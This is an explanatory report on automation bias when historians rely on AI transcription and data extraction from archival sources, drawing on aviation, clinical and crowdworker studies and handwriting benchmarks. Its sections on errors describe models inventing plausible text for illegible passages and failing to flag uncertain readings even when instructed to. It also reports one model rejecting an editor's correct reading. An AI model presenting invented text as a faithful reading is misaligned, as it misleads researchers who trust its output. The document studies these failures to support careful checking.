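# Automation bias when researchers rely on AI-generated extractions from primary sources

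## What is automation bias, and what does it mean to extract from a primary source?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including evidence one could easily check. Psychologists first studied it in people who supervise machines, such as pilots, and later in doctors who use diagnostic software. It now also concerns historians and anyone else who works from primary sources. These are documents or records from the time or event under study, such as letters, ledgers, registers and newspapers. Researchers increasingly use AI tools to turn page images into text, pull names and sums into tables, and answer questions from whole archives. The tools are often right and the original page is often a click away, so researchers can easily stop checking it.

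Few experiments test historians at work in archives. Most of the evidence comes from similar tasks, such as checking values that software has extracted from company reports or scientific papers. How far those findings apply to archival work depends on what participants had in front of them and what they had to do to check the extractions.

### The idea before language models

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described a problem in industrial control rooms, where a human operator watches an automatic controller run a process. The company installs the controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it does the job well. Vigilance experiments had already shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. A classic remedy was to make operators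 keep a log, but Bainbridge remarked that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Monitoring a machine too little when it is usually right is called automation complacency.

Bainbridge also warned that operators who stop running the process by hand lose the skill they need to judge it. Historians who stop transcribing could lose their skill in a similar way, since people learn to read difficult handwriting by working through it. But a reader can compare a ledger page with the machine's text at leisure, while Bainbridge's operators had to judge a changing process and could not check a fast computer's decisions as it made them.

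The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied automation bias in aviation in the 1990s. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of the pilots with that checklist, 75% shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a traditional checklist. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that result when people use a machine's cues as a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They distinguished commission errors, in which a person follows wrong output despite available evidence that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which a person misses something because the machine did not flag it.

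In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured how often people missed events that an automated aid failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students used a simplified flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

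They did this even though they underestimated the aid, putting its accuracy at about 82% on average when it was 94%. The aid still raised their total score, to 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it, because it helped more on the 88 events where it worked than it hurt on the twelve where it failed. A research team that looked only at total accuracy could therefore have good reason to adopt a tool and still end up with errors that an unaided reader would have caught.

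In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues explained automation bias mainly as a way of saving effort. Parasuraman and Manzey, in 2010, explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. A person may fail to look at the contrary evidence, look at it without taking it in, or take it in and discount it. Jovchevski and colleagues turn a similar distinction into two grades of bias. In the weak form, the user never consults readily accessible evidence against the machine's output, as when a researcher accepts the surname "Carter" without opening the page image. In the strong form, the user knows of that evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when the researcher opens the image, sees "Carver", and keeps "Carter", assuming the software is more reliable. The strong form is harder to identify when the handwriting is bad, since deferring to the machine over an ambiguous stroke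 may be sensible. Both forms require contrary evidence within reach, so a researcher who repeats an error from a database that neither shows nor references a page image is not showing automation bias on this definition.

Expertise seems to give limited protection. In a 2023 experiment cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the AI. In Mosier's 1998 study, however, experienced pilots made omission errors more often. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found the bias even in people with only one task to do, such as interpreting a heart trace, which is closer to checking a transcription than flying a plane is. The 2012 review of clinical decision support by Goddard and colleagues described much the same trade-off as Skitka's experiment: the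 systems can improve performance overall, but wrong advice can lead a clinician to abandon a correct decision.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write only that the size and persistence of automation bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability" (whether people must answer for the result). They describe an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A single figure for automation bias would therefore not help an archive much.

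### Trust, reliance and aversion

Skitka's students trusted the aid less than it deserved but followed it more than they should have, so how much people trust an aid can differ from how much they rely on it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats trust as a psychological state and overreliance as a behavior. Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. When the task is to check extracted values, undercorrection means accepting a wrong value, and overcorrection means rejecting a right one.

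| | Checker accepts the value | Checker rejects the value |
|---|---|---|
| **AI value is right** | Correct | Overcorrection (underreliance) |
| **AI value is wrong** | Undercorrection (overreliance) | Correct |

Counting how often people agree with the AI cannot distinguish overreliance from reasonable agreement, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out. Suppose a tool gets 5 values wrong out of 100. A checker who rejects exactly those 5 accepts 95 values, but so does a checker who rejects 5 correct values and accepts all the wrong ones. An experiment therefore has to record which values were wrong.

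One source of underreliance is algorithm aversion, a term from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The paper illustrates it with a driver who shrugs off choosing a bad route but loses confidence in a GPS device that makes the same mistake. In five studies, participants staked a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The 361 participants in the first study played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. Across the studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human.

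A researcher who finds an invented name on the first page of a tool's output might likewise discard a hundred pages of good readings. But the parallel is loose, because participants in that first study had to commit to one forecaster for all ten paid rounds and could not look up the answers. Someone with a transcription and a page image can accept one line and correct the next.

### One register page, four tasks

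The checks an extraction needs depend on what the tool did with the source. *Reading for Structure*, an essay on historians' use of AI, describes extracting data from a guest register from the Hermitage Plantation, outside Savannah, Georgia, which the historian Philip Herrington came across in the Henry Ford Archives. The 159-page register covers 1933 to 1935, and each line gives a date, a visitor's name and a hometown. The entries are in hundreds of different hands, with ditto marks for repeated places, and occasionally several people signed on one line. When a language model first read the pages without detailed instructions, it invented names and merged separate entries. The results became usable once the prompt described the columns and told the model to flag uncertain readings instead of guessing, though some names and places still needed correction.

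Imagine a page from a register of this kind, with the year 1934 at the top and four lines of entries:

| Line | Date | Visitor | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apr 14 | Ruth Carver | Dayton Ohio |
| 2 | " | Mrs J Carver | " |
| 3 | " | Tom Hale, Ed Hale | Akron Ohio |
| 4 | Apr 15 | L Moore | Boston Mass |

**Transcription** turns the writing on the page image into text, word for word. The technique is called optical character recognition (OCR) for print and handwritten text recognition (HTR) for manuscripts. A faithful transcription of this page keeps the ditto marks. To check it, a user compares each line of text with the same line of the image, and then each line of the image with the text, because starting only from the text makes it easy to overlook a line that the tool skipped.

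The usual measures of quality are the character error rate (CER) and the word error rate (WER), the share of characters or words that differ from a correct reading. To find the CER, one counts the fewest single-character substitutions, deletions and insertions that would turn the correct text into the machine's, and divides by the number of characters in the correct text. The WER does the same with whole words. Say the tool reads line 1 as "Apr 14 Ruth Carter Dayton Ohio". The correct line has 30 characters, counting spaces, and six words, so:

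CER = 1/30 ≈ 3.3%; WER = 1/6 ≈ 16.7%.

Misreading "14" as "19" would produce the same two figures but move the visit by five days. Invented text counts as insertions, so a bad enough transcription can have an error rate above 100%. Both rates require a correct reading to compare against, so a researcher who opens a new box of papers has no error rate for it until someone has carefully read at least a sample.

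**Extraction** means taking chosen facts, such as names, dates, sums or findings, from a document and putting them into a table or an answer. A user would want five rows from this page, one for each visitor, with the ditto marks resolved and the year filled in. Mrs J Carver's row should read 14 April 1934, Dayton, Ohio, although line 2 contains no written date or place. To check her row, the user also has to look at line 1 and the top of the page. When a page begins with ditto marks, the user has to look at the previous page too.

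A perfect transcription can still produce a wrong table. The tool might enter Tom Hale but leave out Ed Hale, making him a missed entry, which is something in the source that the AI left out of its output. A user who fails to notice his absence makes an omission error, whereas a user who accepts "Ruth Carter" with the image at hand makes a commission error. Flags for uncertain readings can also lead to omission errors if the user checks only the flagged cells and the tool has misread an unflagged one. Some tools give each statement a provenance link to the passage or image region it is based on. That would help with Ruth Carver's surname but not with Ed Hale, because he has no row to link from.

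A **summary** is further removed from the text on the page. No single line confirms the sentence "Four of the five visitors came from Ohio." To check it, the user has to read all the entries, decide what the ditto marks mean, and count people instead of lines. Without Ed Hale, the figure would have been three of four. A vaguer sentence, "most visitors came from Ohio", would be true with or without him, but it would give the user no number to check.

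**Choosing documents** comes before any of this when the user begins with a question. An archive assistant is a chatbot that searches a collection and answers questions from the documents it retrieves. Asked to "find visitors from Ohio", it might return this page but miss another where the HTR text has "Chio" for "Ohio". Checking the answer against the cited page would confirm the Carvers and the Hales, but it would not reveal the visitors on the missed page. To discover the omission, the user would have to open pages that the assistant did not show, either all of them or a sample.

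## What mistakes do AI tools make with archival documents, and why are they hard to notice?

The best AI tools now read nearly every word correctly in English handwriting from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. *When Models Disagree* (Humphries, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a word error rate of 4.42% on about 10,000 words of historical records, counting every difference from the correct text. The rate was 1.33% without counting differences in capitals and punctuation, which amounts to 139 wrong words, or about three a page.

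An earlier test of the same kind gave far worse results. In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) ran three language models on fifty pages of this material with their own program, Transcription Pearl. Claude Sonnet 3.5 did best, with a strict WER of 15.9%, or nearly one word in six. Transkribus, an HTR program popular with historians, had a rate of 19.7% without training on the particular handwriting. Ignoring capitals and punctuation lowered Claude's rate to 8.9%. That count also did not treat modernised spellings, such as "employed" for "employ'd", as errors, so the fall from 8.9% to 1.33% probably understates the improvement. The pages include microfilm scans and dim phone photographs, and the team kept them off the internet so that models could not have learned the answers in training. But all of them are in English, and they mainly concern the North American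 fur trade.

A historian who opens a chatbot may get a worse transcription than these figures suggest. Humphries (2025) ran the original test, described in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, through Google's programming interface. He set the model's step-by-step "thinking" to the minimum because more thinking made the transcriptions worse. He warns that the Gemini app's version is very different. On the same pages, Claude Opus 4.5 had a strict WER of 9.03% and OpenAI's model 23.51%.

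Researchers also tend to use whichever tool their institution pays for. *Gamechanger* (Minturn, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Virginia in which dozens of library staff gave difficult documents to four chatbots. Nearly everyone rated Gemini best, and every group gave low marks to Microsoft's Copilot, which the university offers its members for free. The group that worked on police daybooks from the 1830s and 1840s found that Copilot got every name wrong.

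### Other languages and harder scripts

The widest test, *METATR* (Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant, 2026), compared 16 systems on 453 images of pages and paragraphs in 29 languages. Most of the images were of handwriting. Gemini 3 Pro came first, with a character error rate (CER) of 28.5% on handwriting and 17.6% on print, but its results varied widely with the material. Its CER was 4.3% on English manuscripts from the University of Iowa's DIY History project and 5.4% on French personal writings from the First World War, but 49.7% on Dutch ship journals and 56.3% on German administrative records from 1470 to 1805. If a model reads two columns correctly but puts them in the wrong order, much of the text counts as wrong, so a CER of 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the model misread half the letters.

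RISE, a research-support group at the University of Basel, tests new models on its *medieval manuscripts* benchmark, which uses 12 pages of a fifteenth-century German pilgrimage account. By 20 November 2026 it had tested 118 models. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest character error rate (CER), 8.8%, and the median was 29.6%. Newer models did not always do better: Claude Opus 4.5, a year old by then, is in the top group with GPT-6.2 Astra, while Gemini 4 Neon is in the bottom group. Some poor scores may have little to do with reading, because RISE counts an answer as completely wrong if its software cannot parse the format.

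Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, tested models on 1,029 pages from printed eighteenth-century Russian books. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested models on 175 pages of mostly typewritten documents from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship, scanned in pure black and white from microfilm. They tested only open models that they could run on their own computers because the archive is sensitive.

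| Test | Material | Model | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humphries and colleagues, 2024 | English handwriting, 1761–1827 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7.3% |
| Humphries, 2025 | English handwriting, 18th–19th century | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.67% |
| Levchenko, 2025 | Russian print, 1750–1800 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36% |
| Boillet and colleagues, 2026 | Handwriting in many languages | Gemini 3 Pro | 28.5% |
| Gardella and colleagues, 2026 | Uruguayan typescript on microfilm | Qwen 3.6 | 11.17% (median page 1.72%) |
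| RISE, November 2026 | German manuscript, 15th century | Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 Argon | 8.8% |

The scoring rules differ, so the rows give only a rough comparison. In the Uruguayan row, Qwen 3.6 had a CER of 1.72% or less on half the pages, but its average was 11.17% because it transcribed a few pages very badly. Levchenko found a similar spread for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose CER was 0.14% on its best document and almost 21% on its worst. A researcher who checks the first five pages of a box and finds them nearly perfect therefore can't assume the rest are, since the sixth could be badly wrong.

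AI tools can score lower on extracting information from modern print than on transcribing a more difficult script. In RISE's results from autumn 2026, the best model scored 99.1 out of 100 on transcribing old German advertisements in Fraktur, a Gothic typeface. The best score for extracting information from twentieth-century printed lists of companies was 61.2.

### Errors that read as sense

Older HTR programs work mostly from the shapes of letters, so their misreadings often produce strings that are not words. A language model also predicts which word is likely to come next, and sometimes writes that word instead of the one on the page. Humphries and colleagues give the example of "furrs", an old spelling of "furs". An HTR program might misread the last letter and produce "furr5", which any reader would notice, whereas a language model might write "furs", which would look correct.

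FromThePage, a company that runs a volunteer transcription platform, makes the same comparison from experience in *Is That Transcription Really Human?* (2025). The company says that traditional programs produce gibberish when they meet difficult words, whereas a language model's output makes sense and can trick even experienced readers into thinking it reproduces the original.

The errors also differ from the ones people make. Humphries classified Gemini 3 Pro's errors and found that 61% changed the text towards something statistically more likely, usually by standardising capitals, punctuation or spelling. In a study of typists that he cites, 68% of errors were mechanical, such as hitting the key next to the right one. Someone used to proofreading human typing looks for malformed words, and Gemini hardly ever produces one. Reading the transcription alone will therefore catch very few errors,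 so the proofreader has to check it against the image, even for lines that seem fine.

An editor of the letters of Presidents Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore found a good example, described in American University's *Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026). In a sentence about presidents rejecting bills from Congress, Gemini 3 Pro read "Vetos" as "Votes". The two words differ by two letters. In a letter of 2,000 characters the mistake would add

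2/2,000 = 0.1%

to the CER, exactly as much as a missing comma and a wrong capital would. The error rate therefore says little about whether the meaning survived.

Gardella and colleagues found such substitutions even in clearly legible parts of the page. The models kept the sentence structure but replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another. In a dictatorship's files, that could make it appear that the wrong person was at an interrogation. The study gives examples but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

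Running the same tool again is a weak check. Humphries found that Gemini, at its most deterministic setting, transcribes the same image almost identically each time, so it will repeat most of its mistakes. Comparing different models exposes more errors, but his comparison still missed 33 of the 139 because all three models had made the same mistake.

### The separation notices

The Library of Virginia has described how its staff found machine errors in work they believed a volunteer had done by hand. The documents were US Army separation notices from the Second World War, which record a veteran's service and previous job. The library asks volunteers to keep misspellings and abbreviations, so the reviewers were surprised to see "co." and "va" written out in full. The first word of many sentences was also missing.

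The reviewers worked out the cause of the errors when they reached one veteran's civilian occupation. The army secretary had typed "worked at Mack's shoe repair. Periodically 5 years." The transcription had "4 or 5 years." The reviewers concluded that the volunteer had read the form aloud to speech-to-text software, which treated the start of "Periodically" as a command to end the sentence. So the errors came from speech recognition, and no model had looked at the page. They still closely resemble those of a language model reading an image, because both kinds of software fill gaps with likely words.

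Some of the errors were easy to spot. "Enemy" repeatedly became "anime", and "Corps" became "corpse". But "4 or 5 years" is more natural English than what the secretary typed, so nobody would question it without seeing the form. Another notice mentioned "mortality records of poles", meaning telephone poles wearing out. The transcription capitalized "Poles", which made the sentence about dead Polish people. An error count that ignores capitals, like the one that produced the 1.33% figure, would not have included this mistake.

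The library's staff found these errors because they review every transcription before adding it to the digital collections. The absurd errors probably helped by giving reviewers a reason to check the rest more closely. A better tool would have made fewer absurd errors, so reviewers would have had less warning that the other transcriptions might be wrong.

### Spelling, abbreviations and illegible passages

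Modernised spelling is the most persistent of the small changes. It accounted for about a third of the 33 errors that Humphries's three models shared, such as "Moose" for the writer's "Mooss". Models do not modernise consistently. In the Uruguayan documents, Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" (bees, properly "abejas") but kept "permamentes", so a researcher who sees one old misspelling intact cannot assume that the others are.

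A transcription that looks authentically old may still be inaccurate. Levchenko found that models transcribing eighteenth-century Russian often inserted letters that Peter the Great's reforms had already removed from the typeface, rather than modernising the text as expected. GPT-4o did so in 59% of files. A reader who knows that old Russian books contain unfamiliar letters could mistake these errors for especially careful transcription.

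How much modernized spelling matters depends on the research task. *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), a study of German patents from 1877 to 1918, treats a modern letter in place of a historical one as a minor error, negligible in the analysis of mass data, and a whole word in modern spelling as a moderate one. A researcher searching for "furs" may even prefer the modern form, but modernization removes the evidence needed to identify a writer by his spelling.

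AI tools may also expand abbreviations incorrectly. "Mar." in a register could mean March, Mary or married. A researcher who sees "Mar." in the transcription can tell that it is ambiguous and check the page, but "March" gives no sign that the original was abbreviated. Gardella and colleagues told their models not to expand abbreviations, and RISE requires models to leave them as written.

When a page is illegible, a model may invent text. Gardella and colleagues show a patch of microfilm with no recoverable text, for which most of the models produced plausible words. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from the models' knowledge of language and not from the image. In an example from *CHURRO* (2025), a study of text recognition on historical documents, a model recognised an eighteenth-century Dutch letter as a letter but could not read it, and its output included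 "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter"). *BHL OCR Leaderboard*, a comparison using 2,165 pages from old natural-history books, warns that models which read full pages well may still invent a great deal on nearly empty ones. Blank and half-blank pages therefore also need checking, though they are probably the first ones a busy researcher would skip.

AI tools can invent text that fits a document very well. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Comparing AI Models for Document Transcription* describes how staff there tried three chatbots on a 1941 tree-planting form. Gemini 3 appeared to read the handwritten remarks correctly: "Ground preparation good, rows running straight and tamping good." Copilot gave "Good soil and everything good. Trees were very satisfactory." Claude produced a longer account of a crew digging holes ahead of the planters. Someone who saw only the transcriptions would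 have no reason to prefer one to another.

Researchers disagree about how common hallucinations still are. Humphries found none in ten runs of Gemini 3 Pro over his fifty documents. Boillet and colleagues checked five documents and found none from Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, and one from GPT-5.1. These results differ from those of the Uruguayan study partly because the definitions differ. Humphries counts "these" for "those" as a spelling error, while Gardella and colleagues count any plausible wording that the image does not support as a hallucination, unless the model simply mistook one letter for another. But most of the difference probably comes from the Uruguayan study's weaker models and much worse images. Historians who use leading models on legible pages should now rarely find invented paragraphs, though those working from damaged microfilm can still expect invented text.

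### Names, numbers and tables

Names and numbers are harder to read than ordinary words because the rest of the sentence gives little help. As Humphries points out, a model cannot tell from context whether a writer meant 1765 or 1766, unless the date belongs to a sequence, as in a journal. Names and numbers made up only 6% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, but a page of prose contains far fewer surnames than words like "the", so this figure doesn't show how often the model gets names wrong.

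A register is nearly all names, dates and places. American University reports that a customised version of GPT-4o misread 12% of dates, 27% of names and 36% of locations in a plantation guest register from the 1930s, evidently the Hermitage one. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current one would surely do better. Still, a project that extracts names from registers should measure its error rate on names, since the word error rate for letters and journals could be far lower.

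Models can also add names that are not in the document. Gardella and colleagues found this in lists of names from the Uruguayan archive, even where the writing was clear. To catch an added name, a checker has to look for each extracted name on the page and be willing to conclude that it is not there. If the list is long and the handwriting is poor, the checker could easily settle for a name that looks similar.

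AI tools can copy a value from a table correctly but put it in the wrong place. On the Nebraska planting form, Claude put numbers in the wrong column. Copilot added columns for age and size that the form did not have, and left out the species of tree. Gemini 3 got the table mostly right, but where the planters had split the first row between two species, it gave only one and so left out a number, 605. The study of German patents mentions a similar error, in which a model extracts the heading of a technological class as if it were a patent. A checker who only searches the page for a number will find it and miss that the model put it in the wrong column, so the checker also has to read the column heading.

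The missing second species is a missed entry, and models' omissions vary in size. Gardella and colleagues found transcriptions that left out the beginning, middle or end of a page. Others started well and then kept repeating the same fragment, often after a long row of dots. Anyone who opens the file will notice the repetition but may not notice a skipped line. One reader of Humphries's post commented that Gemini sometimes skipped whole lines of a document, a problem Humphries had not included in his list of errors.

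Marginal notes are particularly prone to transcription errors. On the fifteenth-century manuscript, RISE found a median character error rate of 19% for the main text and 37% for the first marginal addition. Only one page had a second and third addition, where the medians were 88% and 100%. Missing marginal notes are hard to notice because the transcription still reads as a complete page without them.

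### Do models admit that they cannot read something?

Human transcribers will write "[illegible]" or "[unclear: possibly Jones?]", as FromThePage notes, so the next reader knows where to look. Language models mark uncertain readings much less reliably.

Gardella and colleagues gave the clearest instructions, telling the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]", the Spanish word, only where text was unreadable. The models still tended to produce words for unreadable regions, so the instruction was clearly not enough to stop them from guessing. The word "only" may have discouraged them a little from using the marker, and some of the specialised systems had fixed prompts that the researchers could not change.

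Other evidence is more mixed. Leading models sometimes mark a gap, but a researcher cannot count on it. In *Reading for Structure*, telling the model to flag unclear entries seemed to help with the Hermitage register, but the same prompt also described the columns, which might explain the improvement. The Taylor and Fillmore editor found that Gemini 3 Pro tended not to express uncertainty about words, though it gave up quickly on very bad images. When the editor asked about a word that the writer had covered with another, Gemini rejected the editor's correct reading. Humphries found that about another third of the 33 shared errors involved things like page numbers and damaged words, where the choice was often between "pow", "pow[er]" and "[illegible]".

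The usual way of scoring transcriptions gives developers little reason to fix this. Suppose a surname on a damaged page is "Carver". If the model guesses "Carter", that counts as one error. If it writes "[illegible]", that counts as ten, because turning it into "Carver" takes ten single-character changes, unless the scorer treats the mark separately. Humphries's prompt included an instruction to minimise the CER and WER but did not mention any mark for unreadable text. That is reasonable in a test of accuracy, but a researcher who borrows the prompt should add such a mark.

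RISE's scores for the medieval manuscript measure only agreement with the correct text, so they do not show which of the newest models are better at flagging words they cannot read. A test of how often models guess at facts would not show this either, because a model that declines to guess the date of a battle might still guess at a smudged surname from a few strokes of ink.

*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) comes closer to the archival problem. The researchers artificially damaged images of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions, marked which parts remained reliable, and tested whether models could answer from the readable parts without making up the rest. They then trained a small model to recognise visual uncertainty and refuse to answer, and reported that it beat GPT-4o by about 28 percentage points on hallucination-free answers, with no significant loss on standard tasks. This suggests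 that training can reduce guessing where instructions fail. However, the documents were modern, and GPT-4o is no longer a strong baseline.

It is less clear whether a model's confidence is a good guide to its errors. Language models compute probabilities for the text they produce. Gardella and colleagues suggest using these to find hallucinated words, but leave open whether the probabilities correlate with hallucinations. They may not when a model modernises spelling. "Moose" is a much more likely word than "Mooss", so a model could be very confident in "Moose" even when the document says "Mooss".

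A project can test its own tool's flags on a sample. Suppose that someone carefully checks 1,000 cells and finds 50 errors, and that the tool had flagged 100 cells, 30 of which were wrong. The error rates are then:

- flagged cells: 30/100 = 30%
- unflagged cells: 20/900 ≈ 2.2%

In this example, a flagged cell is more than thirteen times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, but a researcher who checked only the flagged cells would still miss 20 of the 50 errors.

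## Do people catch wrong values when they are asked to check them?

People miss many errors even when the source is on the same screen and checking is their only task. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which the *International AI Safety Report* describes, reports the experiment closest to checking an extracted table. Its 2,784 participants were US residents who do paid tasks on the website Prolific, and they checked greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports.

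### Ten tables, eight groups

After a short tutorial, each participant saw ten tables, one per screen, and was asked whether the value shown above each table was correct. Every screen repeated the main rules, including that a value had to cover the whole company and be in tonnes. One screen gave a company's "2020 Scope 3 emissions" as 533, "according to the AI". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, Scope 2 covers those from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions.

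The researchers wrote the values themselves instead of using AI output, so that they could control where the errors appeared. They based the errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar reports. Some values had wrong digits, some were in the table but belonged to a different year or scope, and others broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions.

The researchers varied three features of the task at random, which gave 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups:

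- Participants who rejected a value either had to type the right one or did not.
- The first three values were either all right or all wrong.
- Participants either could or could not win a £0.75 bonus, which went to the most accurate 10%, on top of the £1.95 fee.

The first three tables served only to create an impression of the AI. The scores come from the other seven, where four values were wrong and three were right:

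- accuracy = (right values accepted + wrong values rejected) / 7
- undercorrection = wrong values accepted / 4
- overcorrection = right values rejected / 3

Someone who caught three of the four wrong values and rejected one of the three right ones would have an accuracy of 5/7 (71%), an undercorrection rate of 25% and an overcorrection rate of 33%. These measures do not depend on what the person typed in place of a rejected value.

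Average accuracy was 68% among participants who had to type the right value and 66% among the rest. Neither is much better than the 57% (4/7) a participant would have scored by rejecting all seven values without looking. These figures come from the preprint. The abstract of the version Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 reports the same main findings without percentages.

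Every group saw AI values, so the experiment shows how many errors people missed, but not how many of those values they would have got right without the AI's suggestions. Someone reading the tables unaided might have picked the wrong cell too.

### Which errors got through

Participants caught 82% of the values with wrong digits and about 77% of those from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of the errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules. If the four wrong values in the scored tables were one of each kind, counting wrong year and wrong scope separately, the average participant missed about a third of them:

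(18% + 23% + 23% + 69%) / 4 ≈ 33%.

The rules also made a correct AI value hard to recognize. To see that the value for the company BlackBerry was right, participants had to know two different ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% got it right. If this was one of the three correct values in the scored tables, as seems likely, it alone added about 26 percentage points to the overcorrection rate (79% / 3), so most of the overcorrection in the experiment may come from this one table.

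Historians would probably do better than crowdworkers at applying the definitions in their own field. A historian of wages knows to ask whether a sum in a ledger is for a day or a week, but a student assistant may not, and would then accept a correctly copied number in the wrong column. Beck and colleagues warn that researchers, student assistants and volunteers may behave differently from crowdworkers.

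People are also more likely to miss an error when the result looks right. Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation a coding task in which a simple mistake led to either an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was unexpected. They were checking their own code, not AI output, but the same habit would make a plausible misreading, such as "Votes" for "Vetos", harder to catch.

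Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 seconds on right ones. A log of how long checkers spend on each entry therefore probably won't show where they missed an error.

### Why checkers accept wrong values

Survey researchers faced this problem before people used language models for extraction. When they assign written answers, such as job titles, to categories, a second person often reviews the first person's choices. Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, call this dependent verification because the checker sees the first result. In their experiments, people who checked categories missed at least half of the errors, and people who checked a list of housing units added only 81% of the missing units.

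The housing-list task resembles searching a register for missed entries. Beck and colleagues did not test this kind of search, since every question concerned a value that the supposed AI had supplied. Survey researchers have responded with independent verification, in which the checker works without seeing the first result. This reduces the problem, but it costs more and introduces its own errors.

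Lyberg and colleagues gave four reasons why dependent checkers let errors through, and Beck and colleagues applied them to AI:

- Checkers try to save mental effort.
- They rely on shortcuts, such as a first impression, instead of judging each case.
- Liking or trusting a source can override their reasoning.
- They expect results to follow a logical pattern, so a random slip can escape them.

The experiment did not test the expectation of logic, and it supports the other three reasons unevenly.

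The extra effort of typing the right value had a mixed effect. Participants who had to do this accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones, so their accuracy did not fall. Their raw average accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, attitudes and time spent. The abstract mentions only the fewer corrections and the extra wrong values accepted, so reading it alone would suggest that asking for the right value makes checking worse.

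Overcorrection may have fallen because a person who has to supply a replacement looks at the table again and finds that the AI was right. That could be valuable in a table with few errors, because every needless correction risks introducing one.

Whether the first three values were right or wrong made no clear difference to how well participants did afterwards. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people did avoid a model after watching it make mistakes, but they saw how each forecast turned out. Nobody seems to have told the emissions checkers which early values were wrong, so some may not have noticed.

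Noticing an error might make people more careful for a short time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people working with an AI agent resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the task came right after one where the agent had visibly failed. When the agent completed a task correctly in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the paper describes the evidence as suggestive. Participants also often felt highly confident after missing a defect, so checkers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something.

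Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more wrong values and were more accurate, although they also rejected more right values. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about sceptical people might explain the difference.

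Research on medical AI is consistent with this but rarely measures performance. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that people with negative attitudes agreed with AI advice less often, but none of the studies it covered measured whether those attitudes made people more accurate. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who trusted AI in health care more also tended to accept biased AI advice more readily in a classification task (a correlation of 0.35).

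The sceptics' higher accuracy depends partly on how many values were wrong. Imagine a sceptical checker who rejects 75% of wrong values and 30% of right ones, and a trusting checker who rejects 60% and 15%. Their accuracy would be:

| | 4 of 7 values wrong | 5 of 100 values wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Sceptical checker** | 73% | 70% |
| **Trusting checker** | 71% | 84% |

The sceptic still catches more of the errors in the long table than the trusting checker does, but also rejects about 28 correct values, twice as many. An archive that chose sceptical checkers would therefore need someone to recheck the values they reject.

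The bonus made no clear difference either. It may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. A larger bonus could not have taught them the accounting rules.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

Historians often ask AI tools for judgments as well as values, such as whether a petition's complaint is about prices or taxes. A checker may find several answers to such a question acceptable, and is then more likely to choose the one the tool proposed. Psychologists call this pull towards the first answer anchoring.

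In 2010 Fort and Sagot studied people who corrected a program's part-of-speech labels. According to Beck and colleagues' summary of the research, people who correct a program's labels tend to make errors that follow a pattern, while people who label without help make more random ones. Patterned errors are worse for many historical questions. Random mistakes in a count of occupations may partly cancel out, but if a tool always read "smith" as a surname and the checker accepted it, the count of smiths would be too low.

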